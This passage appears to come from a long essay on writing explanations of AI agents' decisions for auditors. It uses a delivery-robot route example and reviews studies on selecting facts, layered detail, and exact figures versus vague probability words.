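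The explanation has to include offices again when they decide the outcome. At a price of $14 a collision, route B costs $14 and route A costs $14.40, so the robot should take route B. Route B is $5 better on time and $1 better on offices, but $5.60 worse on collisions. The time advantage alone doesn't outweigh the collisions, so the program has to mention both time and offices.

A program also needs a separate sentence for an action that is better in every respect. Juozapaitis and colleagues intend the lists of advantages and disadvantages to both be empty in that case, but their formula as printed would still select one advantage.

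They describe Khan's method as stricter than theirs and say that it produces longer explanations, because it uses the worst possible value for whatever it leaves out. Their own method uses the values the agent predicted. For example, if some route in the building could pass seven offices, the worst case for offices would be $3.50. Route A's total could then be as high as $17.50, which is more than route B's $17, so an explanation by Khan's method would have to mention the offices. If no route could pass more than four, route A would cost at most $16 and the explanation could leave the offices out.

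Both methods depend on accurate values for each type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues also tested an older training method that learns each type of reward as if the agent were pursuing only that one. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected to collect gold as well if it delayed taking the treasure, but it never collected the gold. An explanation that named gold as the advantage would have reported the agent's values correctly and helped a specialist find the fault, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a forecast of what the agent would do.

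### What an auditor loses without the offices

Leaving out "and passes 2 more offices" saves five words, but the auditor can no longer check the sum. An $8 gain and a $5 loss suggest that route A was better by $3, when it was better by $2. The auditor also cannot tell whether offices go unmentioned because both routes pass the same number, because they matter too little, or because the robot's model leaves them out.

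The omission is more serious if the auditor's standard concerns offices. The robot counts each office it passes as a $0.50 cost. If the people who work there would put that cost above $1.50, route B is the better choice. An auditor who has never heard about the offices has no reason to ask about them. The selection rule measures importance by the robot's own costs, which may be what the auditor has to question.

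Small losses can also add up over many decisions. If the robot makes the same choice a thousand times, it passes 2,000 more offices than necessary. Those extra offices appear in none of the thousand explanations, even though each explanation is sound and sufficient.

Two additions would fix most of this. The program could always state any attribute that the audit standard names, however small the difference. It could also give a total for the rest, such as "all other differences together favour route B by $1", so that the auditor can check that 8 − 5 − 1 = 2. Advantages and disadvantages need separate totals, because $30 of one and $29 of the other would otherwise appear as $1. With only three attributes it is simpler to list them all, but the selection rules become worthwhile with models like the hand-washing one.

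### How readers respond to length

Readers sometimes abandon texts that include everything. *Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) compared visual explanations with an established method that answers a question about an agent by listing all the conditions that apply. Although the agent was only a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, some of the ten graduate students gave up on the text for each of the three types of question. One said it took too much mental effort. For "why" questions, completed trials took 98 seconds on average with the text and 40 with the visual version. The pictures differed from the text in much more than length, so the experiment cannot show how much a shorter text would have helped.

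Other studies measure more directly how detail burdens readers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which larger explanations and repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, the most complex and detailed explanations increased mental demand. These results concern effort and satisfaction, but readers given more detail may work harder and still understand more.

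Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each from a program, with paper sheets that explained its choices. The program found listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs. One group's sheets described this accurately and in full. A second group got a medium version, a third got accurate reasons with less of the overall picture, and a fourth got the overall picture with each song's reason reduced to a single feature, such as loudness. After each song, a researcher asked why the program had recommended it. The researchers scored understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

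The group with the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best. Accurate but incomplete explanations also did badly. Readers of these explanations and of the fullest version expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. Each group had only four or five people, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The participants also knew that someone would question them after every song, which gave them a stronger reason to read than a busy auditor may have.

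More important for audits, the participants' ratings of the explanations' accuracy and completeness differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. The group given full coverage but simplified reasons even rated its sheets as slightly more accurate than complete, when they were actually more complete than accurate. Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, although one of the sheets listed all its inputs. If readers cannot tell what is missing, writers have to tell them that something has been left out.

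People who review decisions for a living may also dislike very short explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings how much detail they wanted. Six chose medium, two detailed and none brief.

The choice of facts can matter more than their number. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, select the facts that caused the action. Roughly, a fact counts as a cause if changing it, perhaps along with others, would have led the agent to do something else. They showed 189 people three clips of a simulated car and asked them to rank seven explanations of each action, all built on the template "The car … because …". Explanations chosen by cause ranked higher than those from older methods that used the same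 kind of fact. Khan's method ranked second to last, and Wang and colleagues' method ranked last.

In an example from the longer 2022 version of the paper, the car moved to the right, and the explanation from an older method included only one reason, that the car had been in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision in the left lane was 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The older method's explanation is shorter but almost useless. This study measured only which explanations people preferred, and they generally preferred facts about the situation to facts about rewards or probabilities. Khan's low rank may therefore be due more to the kind of facts it reports than to how it selects them.

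Selection by cause can also help an auditor notice a missing reason. The same version describes a robot that can head for various goals or stop for repairs. When a repair costs a point, the reward at one of the goals is among the causes of the robot's next move. When a repair earns 2 points, the robot keeps returning for repairs and never visits that goal, so the reward there is no longer a cause. An auditor who expected the explanation to mention that goal would have reason to check how the designer set the rewards.

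Explanations of agents based on language models can omit the wrong things too. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first tested an agent that paused after each step and described what it had done. One of the eight participants pointed out that it did not explain why it had chosen one option over the others. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions, and four complained that they could see the new values but not the calculation behind them. Participants also found many small steps verbose and large ones hard to check.

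Sabouri and colleagues responded by having their agent explain formulas instead of individual cells. If one formula fills 500 cells, the revised agent shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it writes to, instead of highlighting all 500. This shortens the explanation but keeps everything the reader needs to judge the method, although an odd value in one of the cells could still cause an error. The delivery robot could similarly report its collision penalty once for a whole day's trips.

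### A short text with the detail on request

The usual remedy is to show a short explanation first and let the reader open more detail. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, recommend this because it lets people decide when they want an explanation and how much. It also suits how some people read. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports observing users who "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence".

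Evidence is mixed on whether layers make detail easier to absorb. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested short and detailed explanations, shown all at once or in stages, with 32 people. Participants preferred the detailed versions even though these took more mental effort. Presenting them in stages did not effectively reduce the effort, but it did improve people's sense of having learned something. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), Anik's web page about the study, reports that staged detail took about as much effort as a summary. This conflicts with the paper's published abstract, which deserves more weight than a project page.

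Letting the program decide when to show an explanation can also leave people less satisfied. *Less or More* (2025) studied explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. All the explanations slowed people down, but unstructured ones caused more than twice the delay of structured ones that were always visible. People were less satisfied when the program showed structured explanations only some of the time than when it always showed them.

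The main weakness of layers is that readers may never open them. In the main study by Sabouri and colleagues, 16 people worked with the revised agent. Ten used its explanations of individual steps, and only six used the display of formulas and data ranges. Participants described the agent's work in more depth than with an ordinary agent, but they completed about the same share of the tasks (53 per cent against 50). One participant said that trusting the agent more made thorough checking feel less necessary. In an audit, that would be a bad result unless that trust was justified.

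Kulesza and colleagues saw the same neglect with paper explanations. Participants looked at the sheet about each song almost every time, but seldom at the overview of how the whole program worked. They may have stopped looking at the overview because it never changed. Yet half of those who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

The first layer therefore has to contain anything that could change the auditor's verdict, including the main disadvantages. For the two routes, the layers might look like this:

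| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Always visible | The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, although it takes 5 more minutes and passes 2 more offices. |
| On request | The price and cost of each attribute, and the totals of $15 and $17 |
| On further request | The time of the decision, the version of the map and the source of the prices |

This arrangement would fail in the case of the outdated map, because the only clue to that fault is the map version, which is in the layer that the fewest people will open. The program could check the map's age and, if it is above a set limit, add a warning to the first layer: "This choice relied on a map that was eight days old." The designer has to set such limits in advance, so the warnings will cover only the faults that someone has foreseen. To find other faults, the auditor still has to open the full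 record, and an organisation could require this for a random sample of decisions.

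## Choosing between exact numbers and qualitative differences

After selecting the facts, a designer has to decide how precisely to state them. The designer can compare the two routes in at least four ways, listed here from most to least informative.

| Form | Text for the two routes |
|---|---|
| Value for each option | Route A takes 12 minutes, has 0.1 expected collisions and passes 2 offices. Route B takes 7 minutes, has 0.5 expected collisions and passes no offices. |
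| Exact difference | Route A takes 5 more minutes and passes 2 more offices, but has 0.4 fewer expected collisions. |
| Graded difference | Route A is much slower and passes slightly more offices, but has far fewer expected collisions. |
| Direction alone | Route A is slower and passes more offices, but has fewer expected collisions. |

A reader who knows the cut-offs for "much" and "slightly" can work out each form from the one above it, but not from the one below it.

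Exact differences are enough to check the robot's choice, because its cost is a price times an amount, but they are not enough if the auditor's standard sets a limit. For example, if a safety rule forbids any route with more than 0.2 expected collisions, a reduction from 0.5 to 0.1 meets the rule, but an equal reduction from 0.9 to 0.5 does not.

"Fewer" is precise, since nobody can dispute that 0.1 is less than 0.5, but it gives no idea of the size of the difference. "Far fewer" gives some idea of the size, but reasonable people can disagree about when it applies. Linguists call a word vague if it has borderline cases of this kind, so only "far fewer" is vague.

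### A defect that words do not show

If a collision counts for only $10, as the building's owner suggested earlier, route B is $2 cheaper. Suppose the owner had approved $10 but someone entered $20 in the robot's settings, so the robot takes route A, which is a defect. The explanation reads "Route A is slower but has fewer expected collisions." This is true, but it would also be true if the owner had approved $20 and the robot had chosen correctly, so an auditor who reads only this sentence cannot tell the two cases apart. Changing it to "Much slower but with far fewer expected collisions" would not help.

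Exact differences alone are not enough either, because the 5 minutes, 2 offices and 0.4 collisions are the same in both cases. The auditor also needs to know how much weight the agent gives to each minute, office and collision.

| Price of a collision | Saved on collisions by route A | Lost on time and offices | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (robot's setting) | 0.4 × $20 = $8 | $6 | A |
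| $10 (approved) | 0.4 × $10 = $4 | $6 | B |

According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, one advantage of numbers is that people can use them in further calculations. If the text also includes the robot's price, an auditor who knows the approved price can spot the discrepancy without calculating anything.

If nobody has approved a price for a collision, the explanation could give the break-even point: "Route A is the cheaper choice only if a collision costs more than $15." An auditor with no exact price in mind may still be confident that bumping into a cardboard box costs less than $15.

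### When figures mislead

Some figures mean nothing outside the agent, so printing every available figure would not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues note that the numerical value of an MDP's expected utility is usually not meaningful. The delivery robot's totals of $15 and $17 are an exception, because its designer set the prices in dollars. If the designer had used points instead, at 100 points to the dollar, the totals would be 1,500 and 1,700 and the robot would behave the same. The 200-point difference would sound more decisive than the $2 difference, but both describe the same decision.

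Penalty scores have a similar problem. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each location where it is somewhat intrusive and 3 for each where it is very intrusive. A total of 3 could then mean that it was somewhat intrusive at three locations or very intrusive at one, and an auditor may care a great deal about the difference.

Figures can also have more decimals than the data justify. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe a 55-year-old woman who checks her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites. One gives 2.1 per cent and the other 5.05399 per cent. The extra digits are not evidence that the second figure is more accurate.

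One experiment gave 3,422 American adults an imaginary risk of kidney cancer of about 2 per cent, with between zero and three decimal places. The share who found the estimate highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points higher for whole numbers than for decimals. With decimals, the risk felt slightly larger, and the odds of remembering it even roughly were 30 to 39 per cent lower. The effects on average ratings were small, with the number of decimal places accounting for less than half a per cent of the variation in either believability or perceived size.

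For an auditor, the main danger is false precision. If the robot's figure of 0.1 comes from three collisions in 30 past trips, one more collision would have made it 0.13, so printing 0.1037 would be pointless. But rounding to whole numbers would turn 0.1 into 0, so it is better to write "10 collisions in 100 trips, compared with 50 in 100 for the other option". Both options need the same base, here 100 trips. Witteman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

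Rounding can also change the apparent result. If the robot had calculated 0.10 and 0.44 expected collisions, route A would save $6.80 on collisions and cost $6 more on everything else. Rounded to 0.1 and 0.4, the same figures give a saving of only $6, so the auditor would think the routes were tied. The program should print the second decimal place if the data support it. If they don't, the auditor needs to know that the routes were too close to rank.

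Adding a margin of error is not a reliable solution. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States in which members of the public read about research on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. The margin of error made the evidence seem more uncertain than it was, while a plain-language description of the uncertainty modestly improved understanding. For the robot, these results favour a note such as "based on only 30 trips" over "0.1 ± 0.1".

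### A rule for each kind of attribute

The five-slot template in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* avoids such scores. It gives expected numbers for events, amounts for standard measurements, and counts of graded events for non-standard scales such as intrusiveness. This works because a reader can compare each figure with something outside the robot, which is not possible with a penalty total. An auditor can count collisions over many trips, time the journeys, and check the intrusiveness grades against a floor plan, since the grades depend on whether an area is public, semi-private or private.

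An auditor needs the penalty for each grade, as well as the counts of graded events, to check the agent's choice. If the penalty is 1 point for "somewhat intrusive" and 3 for "very intrusive", a route that is somewhat intrusive at two locations (2 points) scores better than one that is very intrusive at a single location (3 points). If the designer had set the higher penalty at 1.5, the second route would score better. The decision record should therefore include these penalties along with the other weights.

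### Where "much" begins

A program that prints "much slower" needs a cut-off, and no single cut-off suits every case. Five extra minutes makes a seven-minute trip much slower, but not a three-hour one. *Explaining vague language* (2024) makes the same point about "large", which cannot always mean "larger than 50" because its meaning depends on what the speaker is comparing and what people expect.

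The designer could set the cut-off as an amount, a percentage or a cost. The following invented cut-offs show how much the choice matters.

| "Much" or "far" means at least | Time: 12 minutes against 7 | Collisions: 0.1 against 0.5 | Offices: 2 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 0.3 collisions or 5 offices | slower | far fewer | more |
| 50 per cent | much slower (71 per cent) | far fewer (80 per cent) | no result, as nothing is a percentage of zero |
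| $5 at the robot's prices | much slower ($5) | far fewer ($8) | more ($1) |

Percentages exaggerate tiny differences, since a drop from 0.0005 collisions to 0.0001 is also 80 per cent. Costs are the worst of the three for an audit, though they seem more sensible because they reflect what counts in the robot's decision. At the approved price of $10, the difference in collisions is worth only $4 and the text would read "fewer". The robot with the wrong price prints "far fewer", so the error in its settings makes its decision sound better justified. Fixed amounts do not depend on the prices, and an auditor can look them up.

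Any cut-off also separates cases that are almost the same. Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, use a scale based on guidelines from the World Meteorological Organization. A probability of 0.69 is "probable – more likely than not" and one of 0.70 is "likely", but 0.70 and 0.89 get the same word. (As printed, the scale has no word at all for 0.895, because one band ends at 0.89 and the next starts at 0.90.)

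If the cut-off between "slower" and "much slower" is 10 minutes, a delivery robot that loses 9.9 minutes on Monday is "slower" and one that loses 10.1 on Tuesday is "much slower". An auditor reading the week's explanations might look for a change that never happened. Missing a real change is more serious. The delay could grow from 11 minutes to 40 over several months while every explanation still used "much slower". Printing the figure next to the word prevents both errors, while moving the cut-off only makes them occur at different delays.

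Giving a cut-off instead of the exact probability does not help. One of Khan and colleagues' early templates uses the phrase "with a high probability (>50%)", which looks precise but is the same whether the probability is 51 or 99 per cent.

Designers can base cut-offs on how readers already use the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 809 people to assign a number to each of seven phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly". For each phrase, they plotted how many people chose each number. The cut-off between two neighbouring phrases is where their curves cross, because a reader is equally likely to use either phrase for that number. A designer could do the same for travel times by finding the delay at which as many readers choose "slower" as "much slower".

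This method is unlikely to produce a good phrase for a rare event, such as a one-in-a-thousand accident, because averaging over many people pulls the extreme phrases towards the middle of the scale. A designer can't simply leave the wording to a language model either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 probability expressions and found that a few matched words to numbers no better than chance.

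### How people read words for probability

Explanations of agents' decisions often contain probability words such as "likely", which researchers have studied far more than phrases such as "much slower". The best-known work concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns an official range to each of its probability terms. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90 per cent.

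Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people what probability the writers had in mind in 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them slightly altered. One group received no guidance, and another could consult the official table of ranges for the probability terms. The other two groups saw a range beside each term in the sentence. One group saw the official range and the other saw a narrower one.

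A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Adding the official ranges to the text reduced the share of estimates that fell outside them from 53 to 41 per cent. It also lowered the median reading of "very unlikely", which officially means below 10 per cent, from 33 to 17 per cent. Many people still kept to their own sense of the word when they could see the range. Budescu and colleagues call the effect of such terms an "illusion of communication", because people assume that everyone else understands them the same way.

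Wintle and colleagues found a larger benefit when they tested sentences from American intelligence reports on 924 people. They measured how far the range each reader gave a phrase overlapped with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent and the official range is 5 to 20, the two share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent for words alone and 66 per cent when the range followed in brackets. It was 39 per cent for readers given a link to a table of ranges, fewer than half of whom opened it. For an audit text, this suggests putting the figure in the sentence, because many readers will not open a separate glossary.

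Both experiments asked readers to recover an official meaning, which is easier when the answer is printed next to the word. This limits what the experiments show about comprehension, but an auditor must at least recover the intended meaning. In a further experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone. Numbers also helped readers distinguish low probabilities from high ones.

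Professional experience does not seem to stop people from reading words like "likely" differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters estimated how many times in 100 a "likely" event would happen, and their answers ranged from 8 to 64. Their average was close to that of the people who use the forecasts. Two auditors with the same training could therefore read "a collision is likely" very differently.

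Words for rare events are especially easy to misread. European rules for medicine labels reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of cases. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies, found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7 to 21 per cent. Numbers reduce the error but do not remove it. In one experiment described in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, patients taking statins put the risk of a "rare" side effect at 18.0 per cent on average after reading the word and 2.1 per cent after reading the equivalent number.

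Context also affects how people interpret these phrases. According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because they know that London is wetter. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that the same expression suggests a higher probability when the consequences are more severe. "A slight chance of a collision" might therefore suggest a higher probability in a crowded hospital than in an empty warehouse, even if the robot had calculated the same risk for both.

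### The case for vague wording

Despite these problems, Reiter argues that explanations will be easier to understand if they use vague terms where possible, because people naturally think in qualitative terms. He quotes a report on an oil well that mentions "minor amounts of water". The engineers who read it know roughly what this means and that so little water would not affect the decision to drill. A less experienced reader given an exact volume would have to work out whether it mattered. Reiter also warns that readers may interpret a vague term in an unexpected way, and calls for methods to prevent this.

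In his example, "John smokes, so he is at risk of lung cancer" is easier to absorb than a sentence that gives a 6 per cent chance within six years and lists the model's inputs. But the simpler sentence would read the same if the risk were 60 per cent. It may be enough to persuade John to see a doctor, but it gives an auditor no way to check the model.

There is also some doubt about whether vagueness itself makes a text easier. Green and van Deemter, in *The utility of vagueness*, timed people as they chose between squares containing different numbers of dots. In an early experiment, people responded faster and made fewer errors with "many dots" than with "45 dots". However, the two instructions differ in more than vagueness, since only one contains a number. The next experiment therefore used four instructions:

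| | With a number | Without a number |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | "16 dots" | "the fewest dots" |
| Vague | "about 20 dots" | "few dots" |

People were faster when instructions had no numbers, but vagueness made no difference with or without numbers. In a later experiment with 38 people, every instruction contained a number. People were faster when they only had to compare squares ("fewer than 20 dots") than when they had to find an exact match ("6 dots"). Vagueness helped slightly with comparisons, perhaps because only one square fitted "far fewer than 20 dots" while two fitted "fewer than 20".

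Choosing a square is much simpler than judging a decision, so these results do not transfer directly. But they suggest that qualitative wording is convenient mostly because it makes a comparison without numbers. "Fewer collisions" already does this without being vague, so a writer may gain little by changing it to "far fewer".

People sometimes cite experiments with weather forecasts as evidence that words work better than figures. Gkatzia and colleagues had 442 people play an online game in which they read forecasts, sent an ice-cream seller to one of two places and stated how confident they were. The forecasts were shown as graphs, text or both. Players earned more if they were confident and right, and lost money if they were confident and wrong.

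| Forecast | Average score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 81 | 78.5 per cent |
| Text only | 101 | 66 per cent |
| Graphs and text | 118 | 83.7 per cent |

Participants scored significantly higher with graphs and text together than with graphs alone (p = 0.03), while the difference between text alone and both together was not significant. Nearly all the benefit came from women, who averaged 61 with graphs and 114 with text. Men scored about the same in every format.

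The text came in two styles. In the first, which used the official scale, a 30 per cent chance of rain was written as "Sunny intervals with rain being possible - less likely than not". In the second, which was based on the way television forecasters speak, it was written as "Mainly dry with sunny spells", which does not mention rain. Players did about equally well with both.

This is good evidence for adding text to a graph. It does not show that words are better than written figures, because no group read a figure in text, such as "a 30 per cent chance of rain". The game also rewarded good choices and never asked players to find an error in the forecast, a task closer to an auditor's. Numbers alone would still be a poor choice for many readers. Gkatzia and colleagues cite a German and American study in which about 30 per cent of participants could not say whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in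 1,000 was the biggest risk, which a word such as "higher" would have made clear.

Another reason for caution is that vague wording suits people who want to persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) had members of the public communicate probabilities and had academic researchers communicate findings to policymakers. When senders had an incentive to persuade, they were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They also slanted their words more than their numbers, and readers were persuaded. A company that writes the templates for its own agent's explanations has a similar incentive, so an auditor has reason to ask for the figures behind words like "slightly" or "rarely".

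### A procedure for choosing the form

For most audit texts, the evidence favours a combined form such as "fewer expected collisions (0.1 against 0.5)". The word gives the direction to readers who struggle with numbers, and the figures let the auditor check the size. A designer can settle the details for each attribute in this order:

1. Find a unit that the reader knows. Give counts and standard measurements as numbers, and give non-standard scales as counts of graded events. If a score fits none of these, replace it with the attributes that make it up.
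2. Give the value for each option if the audit standard sets a limit or if the difference could mislead without its starting point. Otherwise the exact difference will do.
3. Round to what the data support and use the same base for both options. If the rounded figures make the options look equal or change the result, add a digit or state that the choice was too close to call.
4. Put a direction word such as "fewer" before the figures.
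5. Add "much" or "slightly" only if the auditor can look up the cut-off, and never without the figure.
6. Print the prices and totals if the choice depends on them.

For the two routes, the result is:

> The robot took route A instead of route B because route A has fewer expected collisions (0.1 against 0.5), although it is slower (12 minutes against 7) and passes more offices (2 against 0). The robot assigns a cost of $20 to each collision, $1 to each minute and $0.50 to each office passed, so route A costs $15 and route B costs $17.

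The first sentence has 34 words. It would have 24 if it gave only the directions, and the grammar's version with exact differences has 28. The prices and totals add another 23 words. This length is acceptable for three attributes, but with ten, the brackets alone would add about 30 words, and a short sentence followed by a table would be easier to read.

The layered explanation of the two routes showed the prices only on request. The $10 collision case is a reason to move them into the visible text, because an auditor who never opens the second layer would miss the defect. If space is short, the program could compare the robot's prices with the approved list and print a warning only when they differ: "This choice used a price of $20 a collision. The approved price is $10."

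## What experiments show about numbers and words in agent explanations

Most of the evidence for putting a figure beside a direction word comes from research on medicine labels, weather forecasts and intelligence reports. Far fewer experiments have used explanations of an agent's decisions. An experiment that tests whether exact numbers or qualitative differences work better in these explanations has to give two groups of readers the same facts about the same decision and change only the precision. For the two routes, one group would read "Route A takes 5 more minutes but has 0.4 fewer expected collisions" and the other "Route A is slower but has fewer expected collisions". If the groups also get different facts, the result may reflect the choice of facts more than the wording.

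### A confidence figure against sensor reports

Wang and colleagues tested some of their scout-robot templates on 220 people from an online job platform. Each person carried out three missions with the simulated robot, covering eight buildings per mission. After hearing the robot's verdict on a building, people could save time by going in without protective gear. Anyone who did so in a dangerous building died in the game, and the team had to search the whole town again.

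Half the participants worked with a robot that was always right. The other half had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen, so it occasionally called a dangerous building safe. It never made the opposite mistake. Some participants heard only the robot's decision. Others also got reports from two sensors (a chemical detector and the camera), reports from three (with a microphone added), or a sentence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The results for the faulty robot were:

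| What the robot added to its decision | Successful missions | Correct decisions | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.2% | 71.9% | 3.66 |
| Two sensor reports | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.46 |
| Three sensor reports | 93.7% | 87.0% | 5.71 |
| Confidence figure | 97.0% | 91.9% | 5.51 |

With the reliable robot, the explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures.

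The confidence figure had the highest success rate, but three sensor reports without figures did almost as well, and the difference was not significant. The success rate with three sensor reports was more than 50 percentage points higher than with two, though both sets were given in words. People with two reports learned that the camera had seen no gunmen, which meant little when the camera was broken, and they had no other evidence about gunmen. The third report added evidence from the microphone, which could pick up a suspicious conversation. The confidence figure provided evidence indirectly, because the robot's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed. Both the third report and the confidence figure therefore helped people recognize when the robot's "safe" was doubtful.

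Even the comparison between two and three sensor reports is confounded. After finding that two reports made little difference, Wang and colleagues ran a second round with the three reports and the confidence figure. They also removed the advice about protective gear that had followed the two reports. The two rounds involved different people, although that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

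They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, which left 202. All 18 came from groups that had received explanations, and they made up about one in nine of the people in those groups. If those 18 were the least attentive participants, excluding them would make the explanations look more helpful than they were. The second round had only 25 people in each group, and success rates above 90 per cent left little room for improvement, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the figure and the three reports.

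An auditor would learn different things from the two successful versions. A reader can ignore a recommendation that comes with a low confidence figure, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people might adopt a rule of thumb such as a 75 per cent cut-off. But the figure doesn't show what is wrong with the robot. Someone who repeatedly reads that the camera detected nothing while the microphone picked up unfriendly voices has reason to suspect the camera. Similarly, "I am 78 per cent confident in route A" might help a receptionist decide whether to overrule the delivery robot, but it would not help an auditor find the outdated map.

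Readers of the confidence figure rated their understanding of how the robot made decisions almost as highly as readers of the three reports did, although the figure contained no information about that process. People also rated their understanding higher with the reliable robot than with the faulty one (5.98 against 4.70, averaged over all the explanations), so they may partly have been rating how well the missions had gone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports cannot show whether participants understood the decisions.

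### Figures without labels

Numbers can also impress people who don't know what they mean. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of three robots that had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots took the same actions and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in everyday language, such as having to wait for a break between the boulders. Another only announced its actions, as in "I will stand still." The third displayed its five current Q-values to up to eight decimal places, such as 1.32998974. The screen didn't label them as Q-values or show which action each one belonged to.

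The viewers were 96 students on an AI course, who had taken exams on Markov decision processes, and 83 people with no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing the viewer would be to give them a second chance.

The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but they ranked it as more intelligent. People without an AI background preferred the robot that announced its actions on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference among the three. One of them deemed a robot "to be intelligent" because its output was incomprehensible. Many students believed they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, even when they did not know what the numbers meant. A small minority worked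 out that the robot always took the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed that the numbers were related to reward.

Nobody in the experiment saw labelled figures, so this is not evidence against them. If the delivery robot displayed only "15, 17", its readers would be just as confused. "Route A costs $15 and route B costs $17" contains the same two numbers, but it gives the unit and shows which route is better by the robot's criteria. The participants also never had to find a fault, predict an action or judge a decision. The experiment measured their impressions of the robots, and did not test whether the students who believed they could debug the robot were able to.

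The result is still a warning for audits, because technical training did not protect the students and, if anything, gave them more reasons to trust the numbers. An auditor who knows about Q-values may likewise accept a column of them as a diagnosis. Ehsan and colleagues point out that even someone who recognises Q-values learns from them only that the agent expects more reward from one action than another, not why.

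Participants as a whole ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, but its explanations were not necessarily faithful. A translation model generated plausible reasons, like those a person might give in the same situation. People can therefore prefer an explanation that does not reflect the agent's computation at all.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to base everyday language more closely on what an agent has learned. Alongside the agent, they train a separate model for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. Each model learns how strongly its source influences the agent in a given state:

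U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward the agent receives from source c after taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The vertical bars turn penalties into positive numbers, so U_c measures the strength of an influence, whether it attracts or repels the agent.

When someone asks why the agent did not take another path, the program simulates both paths and averages each influence along them. If a source has a clearly stronger influence on one path, the program inserts that source into a template. The resulting explanation contains no figures. A typical one says that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by "the dangerous blue obstacles" and that going up "feels safer".

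Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these explanations by asking people to predict what the agent would do. In the first experiment, 81 people watched an agent cross a small grid towards a green square and predicted whether it would go up or down. The program decided which shapes were dangerous only after the first prediction, so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. Participants then saw the right answer. With it, one group read the qualitative explanations, another read the average Q-value of each path (such as 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down), a third saw a coloured map of the agent's values, and the rest got no explanation. Everyone then made two more predictions.

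The second experiment, with 96 people, used a more complex game based on Minecraft, where the agent had to gather materials and make tools to reach a diamond. Alabdulkarim and colleagues replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that experience of Minecraft would not help. The qualitative text explained why the agent had fetched wood from a sparse forest by listing what it would prioritise next and what problems it might have faced in the dense forest. The numerical version gave a value of 6.99 for the sparse forest and 5.59 for the dense one.

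| Explanation | Grid: both later predictions correct | Complex game: correct before explanation | Complex game: correct after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative influences | 85.7% | 40.6% | 71.9% |
| Agent's values in figures | 66.7% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
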